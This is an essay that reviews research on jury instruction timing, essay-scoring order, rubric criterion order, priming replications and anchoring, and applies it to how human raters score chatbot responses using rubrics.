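A judge's instructions to jurors are partly like a rubric. They define the offence and set the standard of proof, and jurors are supposed to apply them to the evidence. According to *Mitigating Jurors' Racial Biases* (Ingriselli, 2015), jurors in American criminal trials usually get most of these instructions after the evidence, much like raters who read the output before the rubric. Researchers have used mock trials, in which volunteers hear or read a case and give a verdict, to test giving the instructions before the evidence.

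Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman reported one of the largest effects in *On the Requirements of Proof* (1979). By Ingriselli's account, 41% of mock jurors found the defendant guilty when the instructions came before the evidence. The rate was 82% both when the instructions came afterwards and when jurors received none.

It is less clear that the early instructions changed what jurors noticed. Ingriselli reports that the timing of the instructions did not change how strong jurors thought the evidence was or how they interpreted reasonable doubt. But *The Effects of Timing and Type of Judge's Instructions and Jurors' Beliefs* (Goldstein, 1997) reports that when Kassin and Wrightsman asked for verdicts during the trial, jurors who had heard the instructions first were more inclined to presume innocence throughout. The instructions seem to have changed jurors' initial assumption and how much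 evidence it took to change their minds. A comparable rubric rule would be "assume the response is wrong until you have checked it", which gives raters no guidance on where to look.

Later studies found much smaller effects on verdicts, or none. In *Reasoning in a Jury Trial*, Cruse and Browne (1987) gave 60 students a legal definition of grand larceny before the testimony, after it, both before and after, or not at all. The reported rates of guilty verdicts were 27.5% with the definition before, 30% with it after and 12.5% with both. These percentages are puzzling, since a group of 15 students cannot produce a rate of 27.5%, but the before and after groups evidently differed very little. Giving the definition twice made a larger difference than changing when it was given. The groups remembered the relevant testimony about equally well, so Cruse and Browne concluded that the definition had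 affected how students decided on guilt, not which facts they had taken in.

Vicki Smith also found in 1991 that verdicts did not differ between mock jurors instructed before the evidence, after it, at both times or never. In Goldstein's own experiment, 83 male students judged a case of child sexual abuse, with the instructions either after the testimony or both before and after it. The timing did not affect how certain they were of guilt. However, Smith did find differences in how jurors worked, which verdicts alone would not have shown. Goldstein reports that jurors in Smith's study who had instructions both before and after the evidence applied the law more accurately, for example in telling first-degree from second-degree murder, and were more likely to put off their verdict until the end.

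The best jury evidence for giving criteria first is that it helped jurors distinguish between plaintiffs' claims. In *Juror Competence in Civil Trials* (1993), ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois had 48 adults hear a trial in which four plaintiffs deserved different amounts of compensation. Jurors who received the instructions first distinguished clearly between the four, while those who received them afterwards did not. Goldstein reports that the latter group awarded slightly more to the least injured plaintiff than to the most severely injured. Jurors instructed first were also better at recognising statements from the trial and rejecting statements that had not been in it. Their accounts of the case contained more of the relevant evidence and less opinion.

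This result helps show whether jurors' judgments were valid, which conviction rates don't. Nobody knows the correct verdict in an ambiguous mock trial, so a lower conviction rate may be a mistake. But a juror who awards the most money to the least injured person is clearly wrong. A rater who gives the same middling score to four responses of different quality makes a similar mistake, which would add noise to any model trained on the scores.

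This result may not transfer to rating model outputs. The study was small, with 48 people split among four versions of the trial, or about 12 each if the groups were equal. Jurors who got early instructions also received them in two parts, one before the evidence on liability and the other before the evidence on compensation, so they learned each standard just before they needed it. A twelve-item rubric shown all at once may help less.

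Early instructions can also mislead. Goldstein describes a 1995 study by Martin Bourgeois and colleagues that used a civil case where the evidence favoured the defence. Jurors who had the instructions first sided with the defence when the evidence was easy to follow, but with the plaintiff when it was technical. Bourgeois and colleagues thought that the jurors given technical evidence could not follow it properly and had searched it for anything that supported the plaintiff's claims. If so, a rubric that lists possible errors might lead raters to find errors in a response that is correct but too technical for them. That is a reason to find raters who know the subject before considering when to show them the rubric.

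Mock trials are short, and their jurors know that their verdicts have no real consequences. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod studied the question in real courtrooms in a field experiment published in 1989. Ingriselli reports that jurors in criminal trials remembered the instructions slightly better if they had heard some of them at the start, but the effect was only marginally significant and did not appear in civil trials. The finding matters little for rating, where the rubric usually stays on the screen and nobody has to remember it, but it is a useful check on the more dramatic laboratory results.

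Ingriselli's own experiment looks most like paid rating. Ingriselli recruited 412 online workers, who read a description of a crime and 13 pieces of evidence, then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 7. Everyone read about reasonable doubt, and some groups also received a warning about unconscious bias, an exercise to raise their self-esteem or an appeal to fair procedure. These instructions came either before or after the evidence. Ingriselli excluded 50 people who had spent less than 20 seconds on the instructions. Among the other 362, the average guilt rating was 3.39 with the instructions first and 3.73 with the instructions last.

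The difference is about 0.23 of a standard deviation and is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.079). Timing did not affect how well people recalled or recognised the evidence. Ingriselli reads the lower ratings as a sign of less racial bias, but the defendant was black in every version, so early instructions might have made readers more lenient to a white defendant too. The comparison also pooled all the kinds of instruction, including one that covered only reasonable doubt. Being told early that guilt needs strong proof could explain the whole difference.

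Many of the results may be weak because jurors often don't understand the law. Goldstein cites research in which jurors understood less than half of what the judge had told them. Ingriselli argues that timing should matter less when people can't follow the instructions, because they can't use them to organise the evidence whether they hear them before or after it. The same should be true of rubrics. A rater given the criterion "gives the correct departure time" can look for the time from the first line of a reply, but a vague criterion such as "shows appropriate depth" may be no more useful before reading than after.

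Readers given a role remembered more of the details relevant to it, but giving mock jurors instructions early made no difference to memory in Cruse and Browne's experiment or in Ingriselli's. This may be because a role such as "burglar" makes particular objects in a story relevant, while "beyond reasonable doubt" applies to all the evidence equally. ForsterLee and colleagues, whose instructions covered the substance of the case, did find an effect on memory. Rubrics contain both kinds of guidance. An item that names something to look for should affect what raters notice, while an item that sets how strict to be should affect how they score what they notice.

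### When the response can be read again

Mock jurors could not ask a witness to repeat testimony, and the pupils who read the house story had two minutes with it and could not go back to it. Raters can usually reread the output, which should weaken some of these effects considerably and leave others unchanged.

The effect on recall should shrink most. A rater who sees "gives the correct departure time" after reading the reply can look for the time on the screen instead of trying to remember it. The effect on what she takes in should shrink too, as long as she rereads. Alessi, Anderson and Goetz (1979), in *An Investigation of Lookbacks During Studying*, found that sending students back to earlier parts of a text improved their comprehension. A late rubric could send raters back in a similar way, one criterion at a time. So when responses are short and criteria are specific, raters who read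 the response first may catch almost as many of the listed faults as raters who see the criteria first.

A rater who relies on her first reading of a long response instead of rereading it is in much the same position as a juror at the end of a trial, so having the criteria first should help her again. The length of the response may therefore matter more than whether she can reread it.

Rereading helps much less with merits that the rubric leaves out. A rater who sees a criterion late has a reason to go back and look for the fault it describes, but a rater who saw the criteria first has no reason to go back and look for a useful tip that none of them mentions. If early criteria do narrow attention, keeping the response on the screen would therefore reduce the benefit of showing them first more than it would reduce the harm. The size of that harm is unknown, because neither the study of radiologists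 nor Anderson and colleagues' study of pupils had a comparison group that looked or read without a purpose.

Rereading should also make little difference where early information changes the experience itself. The drinkers who learned about the vinegar late had already enjoyed the beer, and another sip couldn't show them how the first would have tasted if they had known. A rater can reread a joke to check whether it suits the user's request, but she can't find out how funny it would have been if she had seen the rubric first.

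The same goes for a standard that people apply as they go along. Jurors who were instructed early gave the defendant the benefit of the doubt from the start in Kassin and Wrightsman's study, and put off deciding in Smith's. A rater who reads a reply before the rubric and decides it is good may check the sum less carefully when she goes back to the reply than someone who has not made up her mind. Two of Heidari and colleagues' teachers did change their scores at this stage, but each by only one point.

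## Whether scoring the criteria first changes the overall score

The form that raters fill in after reading a response may ask for the overall score before or after the scores for the separate criteria. If Ana has just given the train reply 1 for correctness, she may find it hard to give it 4 overall. If she gives the 4 first, she may then feel that correctness deserves more than a 1. The order of scoring is easier to study than the order of reading, because researchers only have to rearrange the form.

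### A quarter of a point

The usual advice to essay markers is to give the holistic score first, so that the scores on separate criteria cannot influence it. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, tested that advice on pupils' essays that the National Writing Project, an American network of writing teachers, had collected to evaluate its own programmes. They took 257 essays from grades 6 to 8, chosen to cover the full range of quality, from more than 7,500 that teachers had marked at a conference in summer 2005.

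The teachers used a six-point scale for the holistic score and for six criteria: ideas, organisation, voice, sentence fluency, word choice, and conventions such as spelling and punctuation. Thirty-four of them trained together for about six hours, using the same rubrics and sample essays. Afterwards, 28 gave the holistic score first, while six, chosen at random, scored the criteria first. Three months later, 13 other teachers marked the same essays, five giving only a holistic score and eight scoring only the criteria. Two teachers marked each essay under every arrangement, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than a point. The table shows the average scores.

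| | Criteria scored first | Holistic score first | Only one kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holistic score** | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| **Ideas** | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| **Organisation** | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| **Voice** | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| **Sentence fluency** | 3.09 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| **Word choice** | 3.06 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| **Conventions** | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Teachers who scored the criteria first gave significantly higher marks than the others on everything except conventions. Singer and LeMahieu recommend giving the holistic score first, because only teachers who did so came close to their standard, the holistic score that teachers gave on its own. However, a score closer to that standard does not necessarily reflect the quality of the essay better.

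They explain the higher scores by *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's word for searching only until one has enough evidence to decide. A teacher who searches an essay for signs of achievement six times, once for each criterion, has more chances to find them than a teacher who searches once. She therefore reaches the holistic score with a good deal of evidence in the essay's favour. Scoring conventions mostly means finding errors, which would explain why the order made no difference there.

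Eight teachers also thought aloud as they marked, and their comments fit part of this account. Those who scored the criteria first arrived at the holistic score very quickly. One transcript has two pages about the criteria, followed by a single sentence about the essay as a whole. A teacher who gave the holistic score first said that it made her second-guess her later scores, and that she had to remind herself that the scores did not need to match.

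### Only six teachers

The satisficing explanation does not easily account for the eight teachers who scored only the criteria. They also searched each essay six times without having given a holistic score first, so they should have been about as generous as the six who scored the criteria first and then added a holistic score. Yet their average score for ideas was 2.88, against 3.22 for the other group, and their average across all six criteria was 2.81, against 3.11.

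When teachers in either group scored ideas, they had read the essay but had not yet scored it as a whole. The six had also learned the holistic rubric and knew they would soon have to use it, but it is hard to see why that would raise a score for ideas by a third of a point.

A simpler explanation is that the six teachers happened to be lenient. Lenient markers would give higher scores both holistically and on the criteria. Compared with the teachers who gave the holistic score first, the six averaged 0.23 of a point higher on the holistic score and 0.25 higher across the criteria. The holistic score therefore barely moved relative to the criteria average, sitting 0.11 below it for the six and 0.09 below it for the other group.

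Singer and LeMahieu expect criterion and holistic scores to move together because they think whatever a marker scores first frames the scores that follow, much as seeing a number can pull a later estimate towards it. This could explain why the six teachers gave high holistic scores after giving high criterion scores. It doesn't explain why the criterion scores were high, since the teachers gave those first.

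The scores for conventions don't show which of the two explanations is right. Teachers have little room to be generous when they are counting spelling mistakes, so leniency would also leave those scores unchanged. The teachers' comments don't settle the question either. One teacher who scored the criteria first felt that she had been too hard, and described her policy as "If you're leaning more toward the higher end, go with it." Scoring the criteria first may have led her to think that way, or she may mark that way whatever the form looks like. In a group of six, one or two teachers with such a habit can shift the average.

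Singer and LeMahieu's analysis treated the 257 essays as the units, and most of the differences had p-values below 0.0005. The same six teachers would therefore very probably show the same gap on another batch of essays, but we can't infer from this what six other teachers would do.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose teachers still differ in severity after training, and their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If all the teachers in a group mark equal shares, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.23 points or more between a group of six teachers and a group of 28 about 9% of the time. The 0.3 is an assumption, but the 95% agreement between markers in both groups does not rule it out. Singer and LeMahieu counted two scores as agreeing if they were within a point of each other, so a teacher who was always a third of a point too generous could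 easily still agree with the other markers.

The order of scoring may still have had some effect. But the experiment would have been much more informative if every teacher had used both orders on different essays, because a lenient teacher would then have given higher scores under both orders.

### The order of criteria within a rubric

Laura Ballard did have the same people mark under two arrangements, but she changed the order of the criteria within the rubric. Her question came from Winke and Lim (2015), who tracked the eyes of nine raters as they marked essays. In Ballard's summary, the raters spent most of their time with the rubric on the left-hand criteria and least on the right-hand ones, and they agreed least about mechanics, which came last. Heidari and colleagues had the same suspicion about mechanics. But the right-hand criteria in Winke and Lim's rubric also had shorter descriptions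 and carried fewer points, so raters may have had good reason to neglect them.

Ballard (2017), in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, gave the criteria equal points and varied their order. The 31 raters were undergraduates who had never marked essays for a test. One group trained on a rubric that ran from content on the left to mechanics on the right, and the other trained on the same rubric in reverse order. Both groups marked the same 20 essays by learners of English. About five weeks later, each group trained on the other version and marked the essays again. Ballard also asked the raters how important each criterion was, tested how much of the rubric they remembered and tracked their eye movements as they used it.

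The order of the criteria affected which ones raters believed mattered most and least, how many of each criterion's descriptions they could recall, how much attention they paid to it and how severely they scored it. The effects appeared mostly in the criteria at the two ends. Their size also depended on the criterion, since position exaggerated the differences for some criteria and evened them out for others.

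All of Ballard's raters saw the complete rubric before they read an essay, and both versions had the same wording. Seeing a criterion in advance evidently does not guarantee that raters will give it the weight its author intended. A developer could change the scores for tone just by moving tone from the end of the rubric to the beginning, so the order of the criteria could explain why two projects that use the same criteria get different results.

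The eye-tracking recorded when raters looked at a criterion but not what they looked at in the essay, because the rubric was on a screen and the essays were on paper in a binder. A rater who spends longer on the description of mechanics may go on to find more spelling mistakes, or she may find the description confusing. The raters were also beginners, and they might hardly look at the rubric after several years of marking.

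The order of criteria might also strengthen or weaken the halo effect. Eleven newly trained Korean raters scored 30 essays on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, once in that order, once in reverse and once in random order, with at least a week between sessions. The form showed one criterion at a time, and raters could not go back to change a score. As a group, they distinguished the criteria most clearly when the order was random. A statistical index of this separation was 6.44 for the random order, 4.68 for the standard order and 4.36 for the reverse.

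One possible reason is that both fixed orders put similar criteria side by side. A rater who has just scored content may carry that impression over to organisation. But none of the orders produced a large halo effect, and the results for individual raters follow a different pattern. Four raters gave suspiciously predictable scores in the standard order, two in the reverse order and three in the random order. Two of them did so in all three orders, so the halo effect may depend more on the rater than on the form.

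### Asking about a part before the whole

Scoring the criteria first might also change what the overall score depends on without changing its average. The list of errors seems to have had this effect in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. To detect it, researchers have to check how closely the overall score follows the score on each criterion.

In a 1991 survey, Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the answers was 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when the life question came first. The researchers suggested that answering the relationship question first brought the relationship to mind, so people relied on it when they judged their lives. If raters work the same way, scoring a criterion first should increase its influence on the overall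 score.

The finding did not replicate in a much larger study. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites, asked 7,460 people the two questions. The correlation was 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with the life question first, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original result. Many participants had done other tasks beforehand, which might have brought other things to mind. But among the 470 people who answered these questions before doing anything else, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, the original study's entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other replication attempt.

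Earlier evidence suggested that the effect was weak. *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, a blog post, re-analyses a 2005 review by Schimmack and Oishi of studies that varied the order of such questions. Smaller studies had reported larger effects, which suggests that studies without an effect often went unpublished. After a correction for this, the estimated effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Three results from Strack and Schwarz were much larger than the rest.

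*The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* similarly finds that, in interviews where people judged their lives more than once, the topics raised in between had only small effects on the final answer.

Question order may affect other survey questions differently. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* cites research in which answers to specific questions stayed fairly stable, while answers to general ones shifted if the specific questions came first. The general answer can move closer to the specific ones (an *assimilation effect*) or further away (a *contrast effect*).

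Both could easily happen on a rating form. After giving the train reply 1, 2 and 5, Ana might treat the overall score as a summary and enter something near the average. Or she might think she has already dealt with those three qualities and base the overall score on anything else, such as the tip about live departures. If half the raters do one and half the other, the results could look as though order had no effect. Stating on the form what the overall score should include would avoid some of this confusion.

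The failed replication is a reason to expect scoring order to have less effect, but people know their own lives much better than a rater knows a chatbot response. After decades of living them, they rarely need a survey to remind them that they have a partner. Ana first saw the train reply less than a minute ago, and she may not have checked the train time until the form asked about correctness. If a criterion leads her to notice something new, it could change her overall score, even if a question about something familiar would not.

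### Being made to evaluate

Scoring separate criteria also forces people to judge more deliberately, which can have its own effects. In *In Search of Negative Customer Feedback* (2001), Chezy Ofir and Itamar Simonson told some customers in advance that they would have to evaluate a service. These customers rated it less favourably than customers who had not expected to evaluate it. This happened with both good and bad service, even when the researchers told people to consider both the positive and negative aspects. Ofir and Simonson concluded that people who expect to evaluate something tend to concentrate on its faults.

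In that experiment deliberate evaluation lowered the ratings, whereas in Singer and LeMahieu's it supposedly raised them. The studies don't strictly conflict, since the teachers were looking for evidence of achievement and the customers for things to complain about. But neither study is a safe basis for predicting whether a rubric will make raters harsher or kinder.

Ofir and Simonson's result also can't be applied directly to the timing of a rubric. Paid raters know they will have to judge a response whether or not they have seen the criteria. If expecting to evaluate makes people look for faults, it should do so both in raters who see the criteria first and in those who read the response first. The result better explains why raters might disagree with ordinary users, who usually aren't reading a reply in order to grade it.

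In one experiment in *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested whether deliberation improves judgment by having students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students just rated the jams, while others first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. On average, ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 for students who just rated the jams and 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons first. Wilson and Schooler argued that people who search for reasons settle on those that are easy to put into words, which may have little to do with what makes a jam good.

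This partly supports Sadler's view that a list of criteria can distort a sound overall judgment, and suggests that the distortion can occur before anyone fills in a score. But the students had to invent their own reasons. With a rubric written by jam experts, they would have known what to taste for, and their ratings might have been closer to the experts'. The result should worry a developer most when raters have to explain their preferences without guidance, or when the rubric's author has listed whatever was easiest to describe. It hardly applies to the departure time, where raters can only get the answer right by working through the reason.

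### From the order of scoring to the order of reading

The teachers in Singer and LeMahieu's study who gave a holistic score first had already spent six hours learning the rubrics, so the criteria could already have influenced that score. One scorer wondered aloud whether she was slipping into analytic scoring when she turned to the detailed descriptions to settle on a holistic score.

Another comparison in the same experiment gives a better hint about whether learning the criteria first changes how people read. The 28 teachers who gave a holistic score first and the five who gave only a holistic score both gave it as soon as they finished an essay. But the 28 had trained on the six separate criteria and knew they would score them next, while the five had trained only on the holistic rubric. The two groups' average holistic scores were 2.77 and 2.79. If learning detailed criteria in advance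 made people score much more harshly or leniently, the averages would probably have been further apart.

This fits the nearly equal averages in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. The evidence is weak, though, because five teachers are even fewer than six, and an unusually severe or lenient group could have hidden a real difference. The holistic rubric also gave the five some guidance, so both groups had some criteria. And even with equal averages, the groups could have rewarded different essays.

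Two clues from essay marking conflict on whether early criteria narrow what people notice. Singer and LeMahieu cite a 1997 study by Wolfe, who found that raters with high agreement read more quickly and narrowly than others and talked almost entirely about features in the rubric. A project that keeps only the raters who agree with one another might therefore select people who overlook unlisted merits. Yet the experts who helped Ballard prepare the essays knew the rubric and still let other features affect their scores. They admitted that they were also judging capitalisation and relevance to the question, neither of which was in the rubric until Ballard added them.

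None of these experiments withheld the rubric until raters had entered an overall score. Withholding it would preserve Ana's uninstructed opinion, while just putting the overall score at the top of the form would not.

The order of scoring is much easier to test than the order of reading. The same rater can score the criteria first on Monday and last on Tuesday, so differences in leniency between raters cancel out. But raters can't forget a rubric overnight, so an experiment on the order of reading usually has to compare different people. If raters' average scores again had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, that experiment would need about 27 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Singer and LeMahieu's.

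## Priming and anchoring as explanations

Even if such an experiment found that raters score differently when they see the rubric first, it would not explain why. The rubric could bring to mind an idea that raters then read into the response (priming), or it could supply a number that pulls their scores towards it (anchoring). Raters could also just be following the rubric's instructions about what to reward.

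Suppose Ana is rating replies with a rubric that has a criterion called "Filler". If the word alone makes "Happy to help!" look like padding to her, it has primed her. If the rubric includes a sample reply with a score of 4, and she starts from 4 and works down, the sample has anchored her. If the rubric says to deduct a mark for every sentence over a length limit, and she deducts two marks because a reply is two sentences over, she is following an instruction. The rubric's author wanted the instruction to affect her scores, but probably didn't intend the priming or anchoring.

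### How to tell them apart

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying how raters see the rubric. The table shows what each explanation predicts, based on the theories and experiments described below.

| Change to the experiment | Priming | Anchoring | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see the same words or numbers in an unrelated task | Effect remains | Effect shrinks or disappears | Effect disappears |
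| Raters see the rubric after reading but before scoring | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains if raters can recall or reread the response |
| Researchers tell raters to ignore the rubric | Effect disappears or reverses | Effect mostly remains | Effect disappears |

Priming changes how people interpret what they read, so it can only work if raters see the rubric before the response. Anchors and instructions can still affect scores when raters see them after reading the response but before scoring it. A strong priming effect should therefore make the order matter a great deal. If priming is weak, any large effect of order probably has another cause, such as early instructions directing raters' attention.

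Telling raters to ignore the rubric is an imperfect test of priming or anchoring, because rubrics also lead people to facts. If the correctness criterion prompts a rater to add 25 minutes to 13:45 and she finds that the reply gives the wrong time, she will still know this after a researcher tells her to forget the criterion. The test works better for a preference that comes only from the rubric, such as a rule that shorter replies score higher.

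### From Donald to Ronald

In an early priming study, Kelley (1950) found that students rated a new instructor more favourably if the experimenter had described the instructor beforehand as warm rather than cold. The description might have changed how the students saw the instructor, or they might just have gone along with the experimenter. The same problem applies to rubrics, and raters have even more reason to go along with a rubric because following it is their job.

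To rule this out, Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977), in *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, hid the descriptions in another task. They told 60 Princeton students they were taking part in two separate studies. In the first, students named the background colours of slides while remembering words, four of which were personality traits. In the second, they read about a man called Donald, who had driven a jet-powered boat without knowing much about boats and rarely changed his mind. In a pilot test, people had described this behaviour in flattering terms, such as "adventurous", about as often as in unflattering ones, such as "reckless".

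Of the ten students who had memorised flattering words that fitted Donald, seven described him mostly in flattering terms and one mostly in unflattering terms. Among the ten who had memorised unflattering words that fitted him, the numbers were reversed. Words that did not fit him, such as "neat" or "clumsy", had no such effect. More than half of the traits the students named were synonyms of the memorised words, so the students were not just repeating them.

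Priming had a less clear effect on how much students approved of Donald. Higgins and colleagues asked 40 students who had memorised fitting words to rate how desirable he was, on a scale from −5 to +5. Immediately after reading, those with flattering words rated him half a point higher, which was not statistically significant. Ten to 14 days later the gap was 1.8 points, which was barely significant. Most raters score a response straight after reading it, which is when the effect was weakest. The words also had no significant effect on students' written reproductions of the description, which suggests that priming changed how they judged Donald more than what they noticed about him.

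In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer reported a much larger effect. Participants unscrambled sentences that were either mostly hostile or mostly neutral, then read about a man named Donald who behaved ambiguously, for example by insisting that a waitress replace dirty silverware. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

*Category accessibility and social perception* (Srull and Wyer, 1980) also varied when participants were primed, in three experiments with 256 undergraduates. The priming task affected ratings only if participants did it before reading the description, and the effect grew when they waited between reading and rating. This design is very close to comparing criteria-first with reading-first rating. Taken at face value, the result suggests that a rubric shown after reading cannot prime raters.

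### What is left of priming

The 1979 result has replicated very poorly. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated its central comparison using a plan fixed in advance that Wyer had checked. They renamed the man Ronald because the 2016 American election had given "Donald" other associations. Across 22 laboratories and 5,610 people, those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him 0.08 of a point more hostile, compared with about 3 points in the original. They also rated separate ambiguous acts, the second measure, 0.08 of a point less hostile.

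The 0.08-point difference for Ronald is about 0.06 of a standard deviation. A researcher would need 4,362 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The original experiment had 96 people, with four in each combination of conditions, and Wyer has said that the article may have misreported a statistic. An earlier review of similar experiments put the average effect at 0.35 of a standard deviation. As with the life-satisfaction studies, though, the less precise experiments tended to report larger effects, so the true average is probably lower.

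Before the replication began, Wyer had pointed out that its participants would sit in lecture halls in groups of at least 50, whereas the original ones had worked in a laboratory in groups of four to eight. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues therefore returned to laboratories in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021). Each of 29 teams ran the experiment once with the existing materials and once with materials it had tested on its own students. The effects were 0.09 and 0.05 of a standard deviation, and neither was significant. The first estimate is compatible with an effect as large as 0.22, so priming may still have a small effect, but not one close to the size of the original.

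The 1980 study compared priming before the description with priming after it, and neither replication did. But if priming people beforehand has almost no effect, priming them afterward instead can't reduce that effect by much.

Replication problems are not limited to studies of hostility. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of experiments in which subtle cues were meant to change people's thoughts, attitudes or behaviour. When the replication team included an author of the original study, the average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, and 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. When the team was independent, the average was 0.002 standard deviations, and none of the 52 attempts succeeded. Defenders of priming argue that the effects depend on details of the setting that outsiders may get wrong. That could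 explain some failures, but an effect that only the original researchers can produce is unlikely to matter to a company with thousands of raters.

The dispute continues. Mac Giolla and colleagues quote a 2023 meta-analysis in which Dai and colleagues concluded that priming is real and survives statistical corrections for unpublished studies. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that such defences re-analyse old studies, most of which were not preregistered, and asks why priming's supporters are not running new ones. Large preregistered replications deserve more weight than the meta-analysis, because corrections for unpublished studies depend on guesses about what is missing.

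*Semantic priming* is a narrower and less controversial kind of priming. People generally recognise the word "doctor" faster just after reading "nurse" than just after reading "cat". Mac Giolla and colleagues distinguish this from the priming effects that fail to replicate. A criterion name therefore probably makes related words slightly easier to process, but that doesn't mean it changes a score.

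Even if a rubric did prime raters by 0.06 of a standard deviation, the effect would rarely matter. If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, the shift is 0.06 of a point, about a quarter of the gap between Singer and LeMahieu's two groups of teachers. It would also do little harm to a comparison between two models if it moved both models' scores equally. It would distort the comparison only if one model wrote more replies that were open to the primed interpretation.

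These failures concern words that people come across by accident, whereas raters read a rubric deliberately, keep it in view and know that it applies to the response. A rubric can therefore affect their scores a great deal even if incidental priming has no effect. Hosking and colleagues called the effect of their error list "priming", but their raters were told to look for the errors, so instruction and attention explain the effect better than priming in the sense that Higgins and colleagues tested.

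### When people know what influenced them

Some priming researchers expected the effect to change once people realised where an idea had come from. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) had 83 students classify musical tones and write down words that accompanied them (*Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*). Some of the words meant roughly "helpful" and others "dishonourable". Half of the students then answered questions that reminded them of the tone task, before all of them heard about Thomas, a research assistant who obtained exam questions for a friend afraid of failing.

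Students without a reminder rated Thomas's likeability at 6.10 on a nine-point scale after the positive words and 4.95 after the negative ones. With a reminder, the pattern reversed, to 5.60 after the positive words and 6.95 after the negative ones. Strack and colleagues suggest that the reminded students overcorrected for the words' influence.

Researchers can look for the reversal as a distinctive sign of priming, but it is not well established. Strack and colleagues had not predicted it, each group had only about 20 students, and it did not appear when students described Thomas in their own words. It also depends on an initial priming effect of the kind that later replications rarely found.

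Overcorrection could still be a problem for a project that changes its rubric halfway through. Strack and colleagues cite a mock trial in which jurors who learned that a piece of evidence was invalid corrected their verdicts more if it had pointed to guilt than to innocence. If a developer told raters to stop penalising filler, some might start rewarding it. Raters who are correctly following a current rubric have no such reason to adjust their ratings, because they don't regard the rubric as a bias.

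### A number to start from

Anchoring has a much better record than priming. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous with *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which describes adjustment from an anchor as one of three mental shortcuts that are usually effective but lead to predictable errors. In the usual experiment, people consider a number and then make their own estimate, which tends to be too close to that number.

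In a clear example of anchoring, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, asked 180 people to estimate the lengths of rivers. Each question came with a hint that the true length was above or below a certain figure, which was either about half or twice the true length. For the six rivers used in the comparison, estimates were on average 1,567 km longer with the high figures than with the low ones, although the two sets of rivers were about equally long.

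Anchoring has also replicated across many studies. Klein and colleagues tested it along with 12 other effects in the first Many Labs project (2014), with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently, including anchoring, but the two that relied on priming, one with a flag and one with money, did not. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, reports an average difference of 0.83 standard deviations between judgments made after high and low anchors, which remains large after corrections for unpublished studies. The 0.83 difference is about 14 times the effect of hostile sentences on ratings of Ronald.

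A rubric may have a weaker effect than this average suggests. Few people know how long the Volga is, so they have little to rely on except the figure in the question, whereas Ana can read the whole reply. Her scale also stops at 5, which limits how far an anchor can move her score. But anchors can also affect people who know the subject. Röseler and colleagues cite experiments in which anchors influenced judges' decisions and experts' estimates of house prices.

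The meta-analysis also suggests which numbers in a rubric could matter. Anchoring was weaker or absent when people just happened to see a number, when it came from a different kind of quantity, or when it was random. So "Item 4 of 30" at the top of the screen should not push scores towards 4, and a word limit of 50 should have little effect on a score out of 5. A score of 4 beside a similar response is much more likely to influence raters, because it is on the same scale and they have good reason to take it seriously.

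It is less certain whether warnings help. The meta-analysis finds smaller effects where researchers offered rewards for accuracy or tried to reduce the bias. But Röseler and colleagues cite a 2022 replication, also led by Röseler, in which warning people beforehand did not change the size of the effect. Developers can't easily screen out susceptible raters either, because measurements of susceptibility are unreliable, according to an analysis of more than 50,000 estimates by Röseler, Weber and colleagues (*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*).

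### Why anchors work

Whether the order of reading matters depends partly on how anchors influence people. On one account, people start from the anchor, ask whether it is plausible and move away from it in steps until they reach a value that seems acceptable. They stop at the near edge of the plausible range, so the estimate stays too close to the anchor. If Ana starts from a sample scored 4 and moves down to 3 because 3 seems defensible, she stops before considering whether the reply deserves a 1. She makes this adjustment while scoring, so it should make little difference whether she saw the sample before or after she read the reply.

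The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different account, *selective accessibility*. As Bahník and Strack describe it in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016), comparing something with an anchor brings to mind information that fits the anchor, and people then base their estimate on that information. If Ana were asked whether the reply deserves a 4, she would think first of its friendliness and its tip about live departures. If this account is right, anchoring is a form of priming, and an early sample might influence what she looks for as she reads.

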